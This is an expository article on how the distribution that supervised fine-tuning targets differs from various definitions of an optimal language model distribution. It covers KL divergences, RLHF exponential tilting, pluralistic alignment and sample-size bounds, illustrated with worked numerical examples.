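# The gap between supervised fine-tuning data and the optimal distribution, and its effect on language model alignment

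## What does supervised fine-tuning train a model to match?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage of language model training in which developers collect prompts with answers and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. The answers come from hired writers, another model, or a filter that picks from existing text. The symbol p_d stands for the distribution of answers that the source produces.

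The distribution p_d may not be the one that would serve people best, and a model that matches it perfectly also reproduces its faults. This matters for alignment, which *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) loosely defines as producing the outcomes a system's users intend or prefer, without side effects such as deception or manipulation.

### Language models and the place of SFT

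A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words: "learning" may be one token, or two, "learn" and "-ing". Llama 3, a model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,000 of them. Given the text so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. To write an answer, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its m tokens:

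p(y | x) = p(y_1 | x) × p(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × p(y_m | x, y_1, …, y_(m−1))

For any prompt, the model defines a distribution over all possible answers, even though it computes only one token at a time.

Before SFT, a model is pretrained. It starts with random parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, and an optimiser changes them in small steps to raise the probability of each next token in an enormous body of text. Llama 3 was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens, mostly from the internet. A pretrained model continues text plausibly, but it may not answer a question, because a question on a web page may be followed by another question. SFT keeps the same kind of objective but trains on different text. For example, a dataset might pair the prompt "Where is the capital of the US?" with the answer "Washington, DC", and training raises the probability of that answer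 after that prompt.

Developers in 2026 put SFT at different points in their pipelines. DeepSeek trains a separate expert model for each domain, such as mathematics or coding. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training each expert first with SFT on domain data, then with reinforcement learning, which grades the model's own answers. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same order, with two SFT stages followed by several of reinforcement learning. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence reversed this order for the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026). After 15.1 trillion tokens of pretraining and about 1.9 trillion of more carefully curated text, the team trained five experts by reinforcement learning and merged their weights into one model. A final round of SFT on demonstrations then addressed gaps found in testing, including unfamiliar formats for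 software agents. That round took 8.6 of the 13.3 days of post-training. The model that enters SFT, p_0 in the notation used here, may therefore already have had a good deal of training.

### The loss and its minimum

Call the model in training p_θ, where θ stands for its parameters. For a single demonstration, the SFT loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that p_θ gives to the demonstrated answer. Over the whole source it is the average:

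L(θ) = −E[ log p_θ(y | x) ], with y from p_d

The logarithm turns the product over tokens into a sum, so the loss has one term per token. Suppose "Washington, DC" is three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8. The whole answer has probability 0.36 and a loss of 1.02 in natural logarithms, and the first token contributes 0.69 of that loss. Each term is conditioned on the demonstrated tokens before it, even where the model would have written something else.

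Which distribution makes this loss as small as possible? The answer needs a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P || Q) = E[ log( P(y) / Q(y) ) ], with y from P

It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Jha, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training*, prove its link to the SFT loss in two steps. The first is an identity that holds for every single answer, since the two p_d terms on the right cancel:

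−log p_θ(y | x) = −log p_d(y | x) + log( p_d(y | x) / p_θ(y | x) )

The second step averages both sides over answers from p_d:

L(θ) = H(p_d) + KL(p_d || p_θ)

H(p_d) is the entropy of the source, a measure of how much its answers vary. It does not depend on θ, so changing the model cannot alter it. Any change that lowers the loss must therefore lower the KL divergence by the same amount. The loss is lowest when p_θ equals p_d, which makes p_d the target distribution of SFT. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) likewise states that the solution of the SFT problem exactly matches the distribution of annotated answers.

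For example, a prompt might have only three possible answers, A, B and C. The base model p_0 gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the source p_d gives them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The entropy of the source is 1.03 and the loss of the base model is 1.19, so the divergence is 0.16. Training can remove the divergence, but the loss will not fall below 1.03 however long training runs, because the source does not always give the same answer.

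The result applies at the minimum, which a real training run may not reach. To reach it, the model must be able to represent p_d, and the optimiser must find the right parameters. Zeng and colleagues point out that exact minimisation is not possible for non-convex model classes such as neural networks, and they know of no study of how the remaining error affects performance.

### The two orders of the KL divergence

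KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. SFT minimises the forward order, KL(p_d || p_θ), which is an average over answers drawn from the source, p_d. The penalty is large if the source often gives an answer that the model almost never gives. An answer that the model gives but the source never does is not in the average, so it increases the divergence only by leaving less probability for the source's answers.

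The reverse divergence, KL(p_θ || p_d), averages over the model's own answers. It penalizes the model for writing what the source would rarely write, but penalizes omissions only lightly. If a model drops answer C and keeps A and B in their old proportion, its distribution is (0.375, 0.625, 0), which has an infinite forward divergence from the source but a reverse divergence of 0.22.

The two tendencies are usually called mode-covering and mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that the forward divergence pushes a model to cover everything the target does, which can leave a model of limited capacity too diffuse, while the reverse divergence concentrates it on one likely mode. Jha and colleagues prove a bound behind mode-covering, which shows that the forward divergence grows without limit as the model's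 probability for any group of demonstrated answers falls to zero. The penalty is infinite at zero, as they say, but it grows slowly as the probability falls, so a model can neglect a minority of the demonstrations quite badly and incur only a moderate penalty. For answer C, which has a share of 0.2 in the source, their lower bound is 0.88 when the model gives C a probability of one in a thousand and only 2.26 at one in a million.

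If p_θ can equal p_d, both orders have the same minimum, and the choice between them affects only how training reaches it. In practice the choice matters, because the model cannot match the target exactly or training stops early. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares the two orders directly by training a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to match a teacher's token distributions. On questions about news that the model did not know beforehand, it reached 38.00% accuracy with the forward order and 11.00% with the reverse. On a tool-use task where it scored 34.02% before this training, it reached 66.30% and 55.67%, respectively. This pattern fits the definitions, since the reverse order averages over the model's own answers and so provides little training signal about facts that the model never produces. But the experimenters kept every other setting at the value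 they had used for the forward order, so part of the difference may come from tuning.

The reverse order is not always mode-seeking. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) reports that the effect disappears when the target is nearly flat, and that in this limit the reverse and forward orders become equivalent. In the paper's experiments on large language models, the reverse order never raised average entropy, so this exception may be mostly theoretical.

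Zeng and colleagues prefer the reverse order when the aim is to imitate some aspects of the demonstrations and discard others. But it also requires generating answers from the model during training and knowing, or estimating, how likely the source would be to produce each one. That probability is available from a teacher model but not from a human writer. DeepSeek uses the reverse order in the last stage of its pipeline, where the teachers are its own expert models.

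### The source, the sample and the one-hot target

So far p_d has meant the source, the distribution from which one could in principle request fresh answers indefinitely. In practice, developers have a finite dataset and minimise the average loss over its entries. Zeng and colleagues use separate symbols for the expert's distribution and the dataset, and define a separate finite-sample version of the loss. Many papers do not make this distinction. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines the loss directly over the dataset, while Wang and colleagues define it over the distribution of annotated responses. The formulas look almost the same, but the first loss is minimised by matching the frequencies in the dataset, called the empirical distribution, and the second by matching the source.

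Ten answers from the source in the example might be four As, five Bs and one C. The empirical distribution is then (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), and a model that fits the dataset perfectly will match that distribution instead of p_d. Real datasets usually have only one answer for most prompts. For such a prompt, the empirical distribution puts all its probability on that answer, and a model comes close to the source only to the extent that it generalises from similar prompts.

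The target is even narrower at the level of tokens. The dataset holds one token at each position, and the loss is the divergence from a one-hot distribution, which gives that token probability 1 and every other token 0. (A one-hot distribution has zero entropy, so the loss equals the divergence.) *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) writes the SFT loss this way, as an average of forward KL divergences from one-hot targets. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, object to this target because a prompt may allow several phrasings or lines of reasoning, so the observed token is rarely the only valid continuation.

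The objection is fair for one example but weaker for many. Xie and colleagues give the gradient of the loss, which determines each update, as the model's probability minus the target's for every token. Treat A, B and C as single tokens. When the dataset shows A, the gradient at the base model is (−0.9, 0.6, 0.3). The update goes in the opposite direction, so it raises A steeply and lowers B and C, however good they are. Over many draws from the source, however, the average gradient is the base model's distribution minus p_d, or (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1), and it reaches zero when the model matches p_d. One-hot targets therefore do not by themselves drive a model to certainty, but they do when each context occurs once and training continues long enough to fit it.

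### Reward, and the rest of the example

None of this refers to whether an answer is any good. For that one needs a reward, a number r(y) that scores the quality of an answer, and the expected reward J, which is the average score of the answers a distribution produces:

J(p) = Σ p(y) × r(y), summed over all answers y

*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares expected reward with the SFT loss. Expected reward is the average true human utility of the model's answers to prompts from actual use, though nobody observes that utility directly. The SFT loss instead uses prompts and answers from the dataset, and scores each answer by the log-probability the model assigns to it.

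In this example, the true rewards are 1 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C. The base model then has J = 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.46, and the source has J = 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.60. Perfect SFT raises the model's J from 0.46 to 0.60. The table adds a third distribution that mostly gives A.

| Distribution | A | B | C | Expected reward J | SFT loss | Forward KL from p_d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
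| Base model p_0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 1.19 | 0.16 |
| Source p_d | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.03 | 0 |
| Mostly A | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 1.61 | 0.58 |

The last row has by far the highest expected reward of the three but the worst SFT loss, worse even than the model before any fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning from that point would move the model back towards 0.60. A model that always gave A would have an expected reward of 1, but whether that makes it the optimal distribution, p*, depends on the standard used.

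The improvement from 0.46 to 0.60 also depends on this particular source. If we swap the rewards of A and C, so that C is now the best answer, the loss, its gradient and its minimum do not change. But the base model now has J = 0.66 and the source has J = 0.50, so equally successful training makes the model worse. Shen and colleagues argue in a position paper that SFT data are structurally misaligned with the ideal. The arithmetic supports the narrower claim that an exact fit to p_d raises expected reward only if the source was better than the model before training.

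## What would the optimal distribution be?

In the running example, a model that always answers A earns the highest expected reward, but many researchers would not call it optimal. Some want the model to stay close to the base model, and others want its answers to vary as people's answers do. The literature uses p* (also written π* or P_ideal) for all of these targets, and how far the source p_d falls short of p* depends on which one is chosen.

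### The policy with the highest utility

Shen and colleagues define p* as the policy that maximises true human utility, averaged over the prompts people send to the deployed model. (In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, which here are answers.) In the example, p* is (1, 0, 0). Moving 0.1 of probability from B to A raises expected reward by 0.1 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.04. Moving the same amount from C to A raises it more, so expected reward is highest when A has all the probability.

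If several answers tie for best, more than one distribution is optimal. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) studies tasks where a checker marks each answer right or wrong. Every distribution over right answers has an expected reward of 1, whether it always gives the same answer or varies among thousands. Infinitely many policies are therefore optimal, and expected reward does not distinguish between them.

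Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, object to a policy that always gives the single highest-scoring answer, even when no answers tie and the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They concede that users may want only the best output in translation or summarisation, but argue that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor. Expected reward also scores answers one at a time, so it cannot value variety for its own sake. A thousand people who ask for a short story would probably not all want the same one, but if one story scores even slightly above the rest, the policy with the highest expected reward gives it to everyone.

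The definition can also depend on which prompts people send, because real models have limited capacity and getting better at one kind of prompt may make them worse at another. If a model could set its answers to each prompt independently, the mix of prompts would not affect p*, since the best answer to a question is the same however often people ask it. Shen and colleagues restrict p* to a class of policies, so the mix can matter, and they note that the mix changes over time. Developers also can't observe the utility directly, so they have to substitute a learned reward, which has its own errors.

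The same paper gives a second formula for the ideal distribution, which multiplies the probability of each item in the data by a weight and renormalises. In the example, weights of 1 for A and 0 for B and C give (1, 0, 0) again. But if no one in the source ever wrote A, no weights could produce it, so the two formulas can agree only if the best answers are already in the data.

### Reward with a penalty for leaving the base model

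Much of the theory of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on a reward learned from people's judgements, uses a different objective:

F(q) = J(q) − β × KL(q || p_0)

Here q is any candidate distribution, and β is a positive number that sets how heavily divergence from the base model is penalized. Always answering A has a divergence of 2.30 from p_0. At β = 0.5 it scores 1 − 1.15 = −0.15, which is worse than the unchanged base model's score of 0.46.

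To find the best q, write both terms as one average over answers from q:

F(q) = β × E[ r(y)/β − log( q(y) / p_0(y) ) ] = β × E[ log( p_0(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / q(y) ) ]

The numerator p_0(y) × exp(r(y)/β) is not a probability distribution, since it need not sum to 1. Call its sum Z and divide by it:

p*(y) = p_0(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Replacing the numerator with Z × p*(y) gives

F(q) = β × log Z − β × KL(q || p*)

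Z does not depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q equals p*, so p* is the unique optimum. It is called the exponential tilt of p_0. Dymetman uses this identity to prove the result. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, derive the same formula by setting the derivative of the objective to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to 1.

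At β = 0.5, the tilt multiplies the base probabilities of A, B and C by 7.39, 3.32 and 1. The products are 0.739, 1.992 and 0.3, and dividing them by their sum gives probabilities of about (0.24, 0.66, 0.10), with J = 0.64. At β = 0.2, the factors are 148, 20.1 and 1, and the probabilities are about (0.55, 0.44, 0.01), with J = 0.81.

At β = 0.5, the optimal model still gives B a higher probability than A, although A is the better answer. Li and Liu explain that the log-odds of two answers under the tilt equal their log-odds under p_0 plus their difference in reward divided by β. Under p_0, B is six times as likely as A, so A starts log 6 = 1.79 behind. A's reward is 0.4 higher, so A overtakes B only when 0.4/β exceeds 1.79, which requires β to be below about 0.22.

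If β is very large, p* is almost the same as p_0. Dymetman shows that, for right-or-wrong rewards, p* approaches the base model restricted to right answers as β approaches zero, with their relative probabilities unchanged. If A and B were both right and C wrong, the limit would be (0.14, 0.86, 0). All distributions over only right answers have the same expected reward, so the penalty determines which of them p* approaches.

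One argument for this distribution comes from Korbak and colleagues, who interpret p* as a Bayesian posterior, with p_0 as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. On this interpretation, the penalty is part of the definition of good behaviour. They also credit the penalty with preserving the base model's fluency and diversity. *Alignment as Distribution Learning* (2025) gives a more sceptical account, because the reward term alone favours a deterministic model and only the penalty prevents one. The Bayesian interpretation explains the form of p* but not the value of β, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it offers limited guidance on such settings.

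The value of β strongly affects diversity. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. At β = 0.001, their example of a low setting, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Answers with equal rewards keep their base-model ratio at every β, so a good answer that the base model rarely gives stays rare relative to equally good common ones. A model that loses its variety may therefore be fitting its target correctly. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the rewards of good but rare answers until all good answers are equally likely at the optimum, which in effect means choosing a different p*.

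The tilt also changes with the base model. If p_0 gave each answer a probability of one third, the same rewards with β = 0.5 would produce (0.63, 0.28, 0.09) instead of (0.24, 0.66, 0.10). Two developers with the same dataset and the same idea of a good answer can therefore have different optimal distributions, only because they started from different models. (Whether p_0 also limits what training can reach is a separate question.)

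### An expert or a population as the target

Another approach takes an expert's distribution as the one to learn. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) does this by treating the dataset as a record of expert behaviour. SFT then corresponds to behaviour cloning, the simplest method of learning from demonstrations, which Sun describes as assuming that the demonstrator acts optimally. Under that assumption, p_d equals p* and there is no gap. This is a strong assumption about hired writers working to a deadline, so others replace them with an ideal expert.

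*Alignment as Distribution Learning* assumes an "oracle" language model that nobody can query but whose probabilities show up in people's preferences:

P(a preferred to b) = p*(a)^γ / ( p*(a)^γ + p*(b)^γ )

If people prefer B to A five times out of eight and γ is 1, the ideal model gives B 5/3 times as often as A. If γ is 0.5, the ratio for the same preferences is 25/9, or about 2.8. Developers set γ by hand, usually between 0 and 1, so the preferences alone do not determine the ideal model. For a fixed γ, the paper proves that with n comparisons, the forward KL divergence from p* to the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The proof assumes that p* is in the model class and that the compared answers cover those p* would give.

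The formula also makes p* proportional to exp(r/γ), where r is the reward learned from preferences. This is an exponential tilt of a uniform base model, so p_0 no longer affects the target. But the link between preference and frequency is an assumption, and it is more plausible for a choice between two good phrasings than for arithmetic. If careless raters choose a wrong sum over the right one 5% of the time, then with γ = 1 an ideal model choosing between the two would also choose the wrong sum 5% of the time.

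Work on pluralistic alignment, which treats disagreement between people as part of the target, often takes that target from a real population instead. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example that if 70% of a population holds an opinion, the model should express it 70% of the time. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, call this Distributional Pluralism and illustrate it with an imaginary survey on whether a city should expand its car-free streets, in which 50% want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change. A model that always recommended the broad expansion would fail by this standard, even if it argued the case well.

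A model can also respect disagreement while giving everyone the same answer. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish frequency matching from Overton Pluralism, which requires a model to cover the range of views that people support. One answer that set out all three positions on car-free streets would meet this requirement. It seems more useful to someone who asks once, since a single draw from the population's distribution would give them only one opinion. Frequency matching also reproduces false beliefs, so if 30% of people believe something false, the matched model asserts it 30% of the time. Frequency matching makes more sense for simulating a survey than for giving advice.

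*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that many papers audit models for misalignment but few train a model so that its outputs match a distribution of human values. One earlier method combines language models of different communities, weighted by their share of the population. This method assumes that each model represents its community well, which is hard to test.

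### How far the source is from each optimum

The table compares the same source, p_d = (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), with the optimum under each definition. It includes two hypothetical populations, one of which divides in the same proportions as the writers.

| Standard | p* over A, B, C | Expected reward of p* | KL(p_d \|\| p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | infinite |
| Reward with penalty, β = 0.2 | (0.55, 0.44, 0.01) | 0.81 | 0.46 |
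| Reward with penalty, β = 0.5 | (0.24, 0.66, 0.10) | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Population that divides 50/30/20 | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Population that divides as the writers do | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.60 | 0 |

The source's expected reward is 0.60, which is 0.40 below that of the highest-utility policy but only 0.04 below that of the tilt at β = 0.5. Shen and colleagues' claim of structural misalignment is almost true by definition under their own standard, because any source that ever gives a second-best answer has a gap. If the aim is instead to match a population, the gap disappears when the writers are a fair sample of it, so the claim becomes an empirical one about who wrote the data.

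The gap from the tilt can also be zero, but only if p_d happens to have the right form, and here no value of β works. The source's preference for A over C, relative to the base model, fits β = 0.66, while its preference for B over C fits β = 2.69. But Li and Liu show that any source the base model can imitate is the optimal tilt for a different reward, β × log(p_d/p_0). When this reward is scaled so that A gets 1 and C gets 0, B gets only 0.15, compared with its true reward of 0.6. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the same method to construct a reward whose optimum is a chosen target. Calling a distribution the optimal tilt of p_0 is therefore not very informative unless the reward was fixed independently.

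Once p* is fixed, one still has to choose how to measure distance from it. In an example with five answers, three of them right, Dymetman takes the base model restricted to right answers as the reference. One candidate has a total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) of 0.07 from the reference and is right 93% of the time. Another is at a distance of 0.54 but is right 98% of the time. When β is small enough, the second scores better on the penalised objective, even though it is much farther from the reference.

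### Whose utility counts?

All of this assumes there is a standard to apply. Korbak and colleagues cite two RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time, and argue that such diversity makes a "ground truth" for the reward problematic. Most RLHF studies had also recruited annotators only from the United States, or only from the United States and Southeast Asia. Some of the disagreement must be carelessness or near-ties, since two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. The rest presumably reflects different values, in which case "true human utility" has no definite meaning until someone decides how to combine those values.

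Suppose one group scores A, B and C at 1, 0.6 and 0, as before, and another scores them at 0, 0.6 and 1. If p* maximises average utility, the optimal model always answers A when the first group makes up more than 60% of the population and always answers C when it makes up less than 40%. In between, it always answers B, the compromise. The optimum is well defined for any given mix of people, but it changes abruptly at these two thresholds.

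Averages also require utilities, but developers usually collect comparisons. Suppose three annotators rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, and no reward can score A above B, B above C and C above A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward can represent majority preferences only when there is no such cycle. They also prove that under the Luce model, a probabilistic account of how people rank things, the chance of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of possible answers grows. This result is less damaging than it sounds, because a cycle among answers that nobody would choose is harmless. Their proof that the chance of any answer beating every other by a majority goes to zero is more troubling.

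An alternative standard is Nash learning from human feedback, in which each of two models is trained to produce answers that people prefer to the other's. The optimum is a Nash equilibrium, where neither model can make its answers preferred more often by changing them. For the cycle above, the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time, so the optimal distribution is varied even without a KL penalty.

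Disagreement about p* may matter less for choosing a training method than it seems, because a developer can compare two training targets without knowing the best possible one. For the penalised objective, Dymetman's comparison of two candidates uses only the differences in their expected rewards and in their divergences from p_0. At β = 0.5, the source beats the base model by 0.14 − 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.06. Some comparisons do not require agreement on whose utility counts. The source gives the two groups above average utilities of 0.60 and 0.50. A target of (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) gives them 0.62 and 0.52, so both groups should prefer it, although they would never agree on an optimum.

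This reply works only if the standard produces a ranking, and majority voting does not when preferences form a cycle. Reasonable standards can also give different rankings. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) gives a case where one policy has the higher average reward, 0.73 against 0.69, but people prefer the other's answer 50 times out of 99. This is possible because average reward reflects how much better an answer is, which a vote does not measure. The two groups above also rank the base model and the source in opposite orders, so the developer has to weight the groups. Fine-tuning on that source raises average utility only if the first group is more than about 53% of the population.

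For this reason Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state "whose preferences define success". They imagine two groups of equal size, one choosing option A 80% of the time and the other 20%, and a model that chooses A 20% of the time for the first group and 80% for the second. The model matches the overall population rate of 50% exactly, but its total variation distance from each group is 0.6. A model that chose A half the time for both groups would match the population equally well, and its distance from each group would be only 0.3.

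## Why does a finite dataset fall short of the optimum?

A model trained on a finite dataset can fall short of the optimum because the source does not give the best answers, or because the model does not match the source. Subtracting the source's expected reward and adding it back separates the two:

J(p*) − J(p_θ) = [ J(p*) − J(p_d) ] + [ J(p_d) − J(p_θ) ]

The left bracket is the source gap and the right bracket is the fitting gap. In the running example, the optimum with a penalty of β = 0.2 has J = 0.81 and the source has J = 0.60, so the source gap is 0.21. If SFT has brought the model to (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), which has J = 0.55, the fitting gap is 0.05.

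This optimum maximises the penalised objective F, not J, so one could also use F to split the gap into a source gap and a fitting gap. The source gap is then β × KL(p_d || p*) = 0.2 × 0.46 = 0.09, and the fitting gap is 0.04.

More answers from the same source reduce the fitting gap but leave the source gap at 0.21. Suppose a model exactly reproduces the frequencies in a sample of n answers. The rewards of single answers from this source have a standard deviation of 0.35, so the model's expected reward typically differs from the source's 0.60 by about 0.35/√n, which is 0.11 for ten answers and 0.011 for a thousand. The model's expected reward can also be higher than the source's. For example, a sample of four As, five Bs and one C gives J = 0.70, so the fitting gap is −0.10.

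### What more data from the same source cannot fix

More data does not remove the writers' mistakes and habits. If they get 5% of arithmetic questions wrong, a million more answers only bring the model's error rate closer to 5%. More data does not remove the effect of faulty labels either. If a broken script replaces 10% of the answers in the example with C, the source's expected reward falls from 0.60 to 0.54.

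Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, study SFT on model drafts that users have edited. Their analysis lets the quality of the edits vary, since a user may fix everything that is wrong with a draft or only part of it. They bound the remaining shortfall by the sum of two terms. The first falls below any chosen ε once the dataset has on the order of 1/ε² edits. The second is at most of order (1 − γ) × D, where γ is the lowest probability, across all drafts, that a user writes the best answer, and D is the total variation distance between the drafting model and the optimum. This second term does not depend on the number of edits, and it is zero only if users always write the best answer or the drafts were already optimal. Because it is an upper bound, it does not prove that the shortfall persists.

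Their experiment gives more direct evidence. A language model played the user and edited summaries according to a hidden list of preferences. A "strong" user applied the whole list to every draft, and a "weak" user applied only some of it each time. The same ideal summary would satisfy both. Misra and colleagues fine-tuned one model on 20,000 edits from the strong user and another on 20,000 from the weak user, then measured how much editing the strong user still had to do, relative to the length of each answer. This ratio was 0.95 before training, 0.54 after training on the strong user's edits and 0.93 after training on the weak user's. The difference was much smaller on email writing, with 10,000 edits from each user, where the ratio fell from about 0.5 to 0.42 with the strong user's edits and 0.45 with the weak user's.

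The weak user's result for summaries varied a lot between runs, with a reported spread of 0.19. But when a different language model played the user at test time, the figures were 0.49 and 0.77, each with a spread of 0.01. So the value of the same amount of data depended heavily on who wrote it. The experiment did not vary the number of edits, so it does not show how much additional edits from the weak user would have helped.

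Missing prompts are a third cause, and they are harder to classify as a source gap or a fitting gap. The writers would presumably answer any prompt somehow, so p_d exists even for prompts that the dataset never contains. But if the source never supplies a kind of prompt, more data from it will not directly train the model on that kind. Suppose such prompts make up 20% of those in use, and the model still answers them as the base model would, with J = 0.46. If it matches the source's 0.60 on the rest, its average is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.46 = 0.57. The loss of 0.03 looks like a fitting gap, but like a source gap, it does not shrink as the dataset grows. In practice the loss may be smaller, since fine-tuning on one kind of prompt often changes answers to others.

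Shen and colleagues claim that scale alone cannot close the gap between the data and the optimal distribution. Their position paper lists noisy data, changing prompts and exposure bias (the model trains on text written by others but must continue its own) among the causes, but does not measure how much each contributes. For noise and missing prompts, the claim follows from the split, provided that "scale" means more data from the same source. Exposure bias is part of the fitting gap, so it needs a separate argument.

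### How close the model gets to its source

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total variation distance between source and model limits the fitting gap. The gap is the sum of (p_d(y) − p_θ(y)) × r(y) over all answers. An answer to which the model gives too little probability adds at most the missing probability, and an answer to which it gives too much adds nothing. The missing probabilities sum to the total variation distance, TV. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then connects this distance to the KL divergence:

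J(p_d) − J(p_θ) ≤ TV(p_d, p_θ) ≤ √( KL(p_d || p_θ) / 2 )

For the fitted model above, the distance is 0.05, which equals the fitting gap because all the misplaced probability has moved from the best answer to the worst. The divergence is 0.010, which gives a bound of 0.07.

This divergence is the SFT loss minus its minimum, so a lower loss on fresh answers from the source lowers the bound on the fitting gap. Because of the square root, though, halving the bound requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter of its value. The bound is also weak for long answers, since the divergence adds up over tokens. An average excess of 0.001 per token gives a divergence of 1 for a 1,000-token answer, and the bound is then 0.71. At 2,000 tokens the bound reaches 1, which any model satisfies.

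*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far a trained model can be from the source of its demonstrations. The bound uses the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities and stays finite even if the model gives a demonstrated answer zero probability. Suppose training selects the best-fitting model from N candidates, one of which equals the source, using n demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared distance is at most 2 log(N/δ)/n, and the lost reward is at most the distance. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the model loses at most 0.058 after 10,000 demonstrations and at most 0.0058 after a million. A real network has far more than a million possible settings, so these figures illustrate how the bound improves with more data, not how much reward a real model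 would lose.

For some tasks, the shortfall of SFT is at least of order σ/√n, where n is the number of successful solutions in the data and σ measures how much those solutions vary. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2026) reports this lower bound and credits it to Setlur and colleagues (2025). The paper's reward is higher when a solution arrives earlier, so it is roughly the number of tokens left in a fixed budget. If σ is 100 tokens, 400 solutions leave a shortfall of order 5 tokens and 1,600 leave one of order 2.5. The paper states that σ is largest when the budget is about as long as the base model's average time to a correct solution, because the data then mix lucky short solutions with ones that barely fit. The bound implies slow progress, but it tends to zero as n grows, so it does not support the claim that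 some shortfall must remain however large the dataset is.

#### Rare cases and unseen mass

A small dataset may lack outputs that the source sometimes produces. In the running example, the probability that ten answers include no C is 0.8^10 ≈ 0.11. The unseen mass is the total probability of the outputs that the source can produce but the dataset lacks.

The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next example will be of a new kind, without any knowledge of the source. It is the number of kinds that occur exactly once in the dataset, divided by the number of examples, n. If one example is set aside at random, the rest will include another of its kind unless that kind occurred only once. The estimate is therefore the chance that an example is new to the other n − 1, which is almost the same as the chance that the next example will be new to all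 n. If 1,500 topics occur only once in a dataset of 10,000 prompts, the next prompt has about a 15% chance of being on a new topic.

The estimate of unseen mass depends on what counts as the same item. Almost every long answer is unique as a string of tokens, so the unseen mass of exact answers is close to 1, but a model can write a good answer without having seen that exact one. Topics or skills are more informative categories, although someone has to decide their boundaries. If the model matches the source on every topic in the dataset, its loss from the missing topics is at most their unseen mass, and less if it generalises to them.

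Unseen mass can fall slowly when there are many rare topics. Suppose the frequency of the k-th most common topic is proportional to 1/k². The expected unseen mass after n examples is then about 0.69/√n, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as much data. It is about 0.7% after 10,000 examples and 0.07% after a million.

Pretraining changes this picture, since the model may already know a topic that the SFT data barely mention. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Prior Barriers*, model SFT as Bayesian updating over "concepts", which are possible rules for answering prompts. The pretrained model gives each concept some initial support, and the demonstrations then shift support towards the concepts that explain them best. For a target concept, the prior barrier B is the logarithm of the ratio between the support for its strongest competitor and its own. The evidence ε is the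 average KL divergence per example between the target's answers and those of the competitor that is hardest to distinguish from it. Once n passes a certain threshold, the following bound holds with high probability:

support left on competing concepts ≤ (1/m) × exp(B − nε/8)

Here m is a constant that reflects how much initial support lies close to the target. The barrier B stays fixed while the evidence accumulates, so the bound falls exponentially with n. If m = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, reducing the competitors' support to 1% takes about 550 examples when B is zero. If the strongest competitor starts with 1,000 times the target's support, it takes about 1,100, which is only twice as many.

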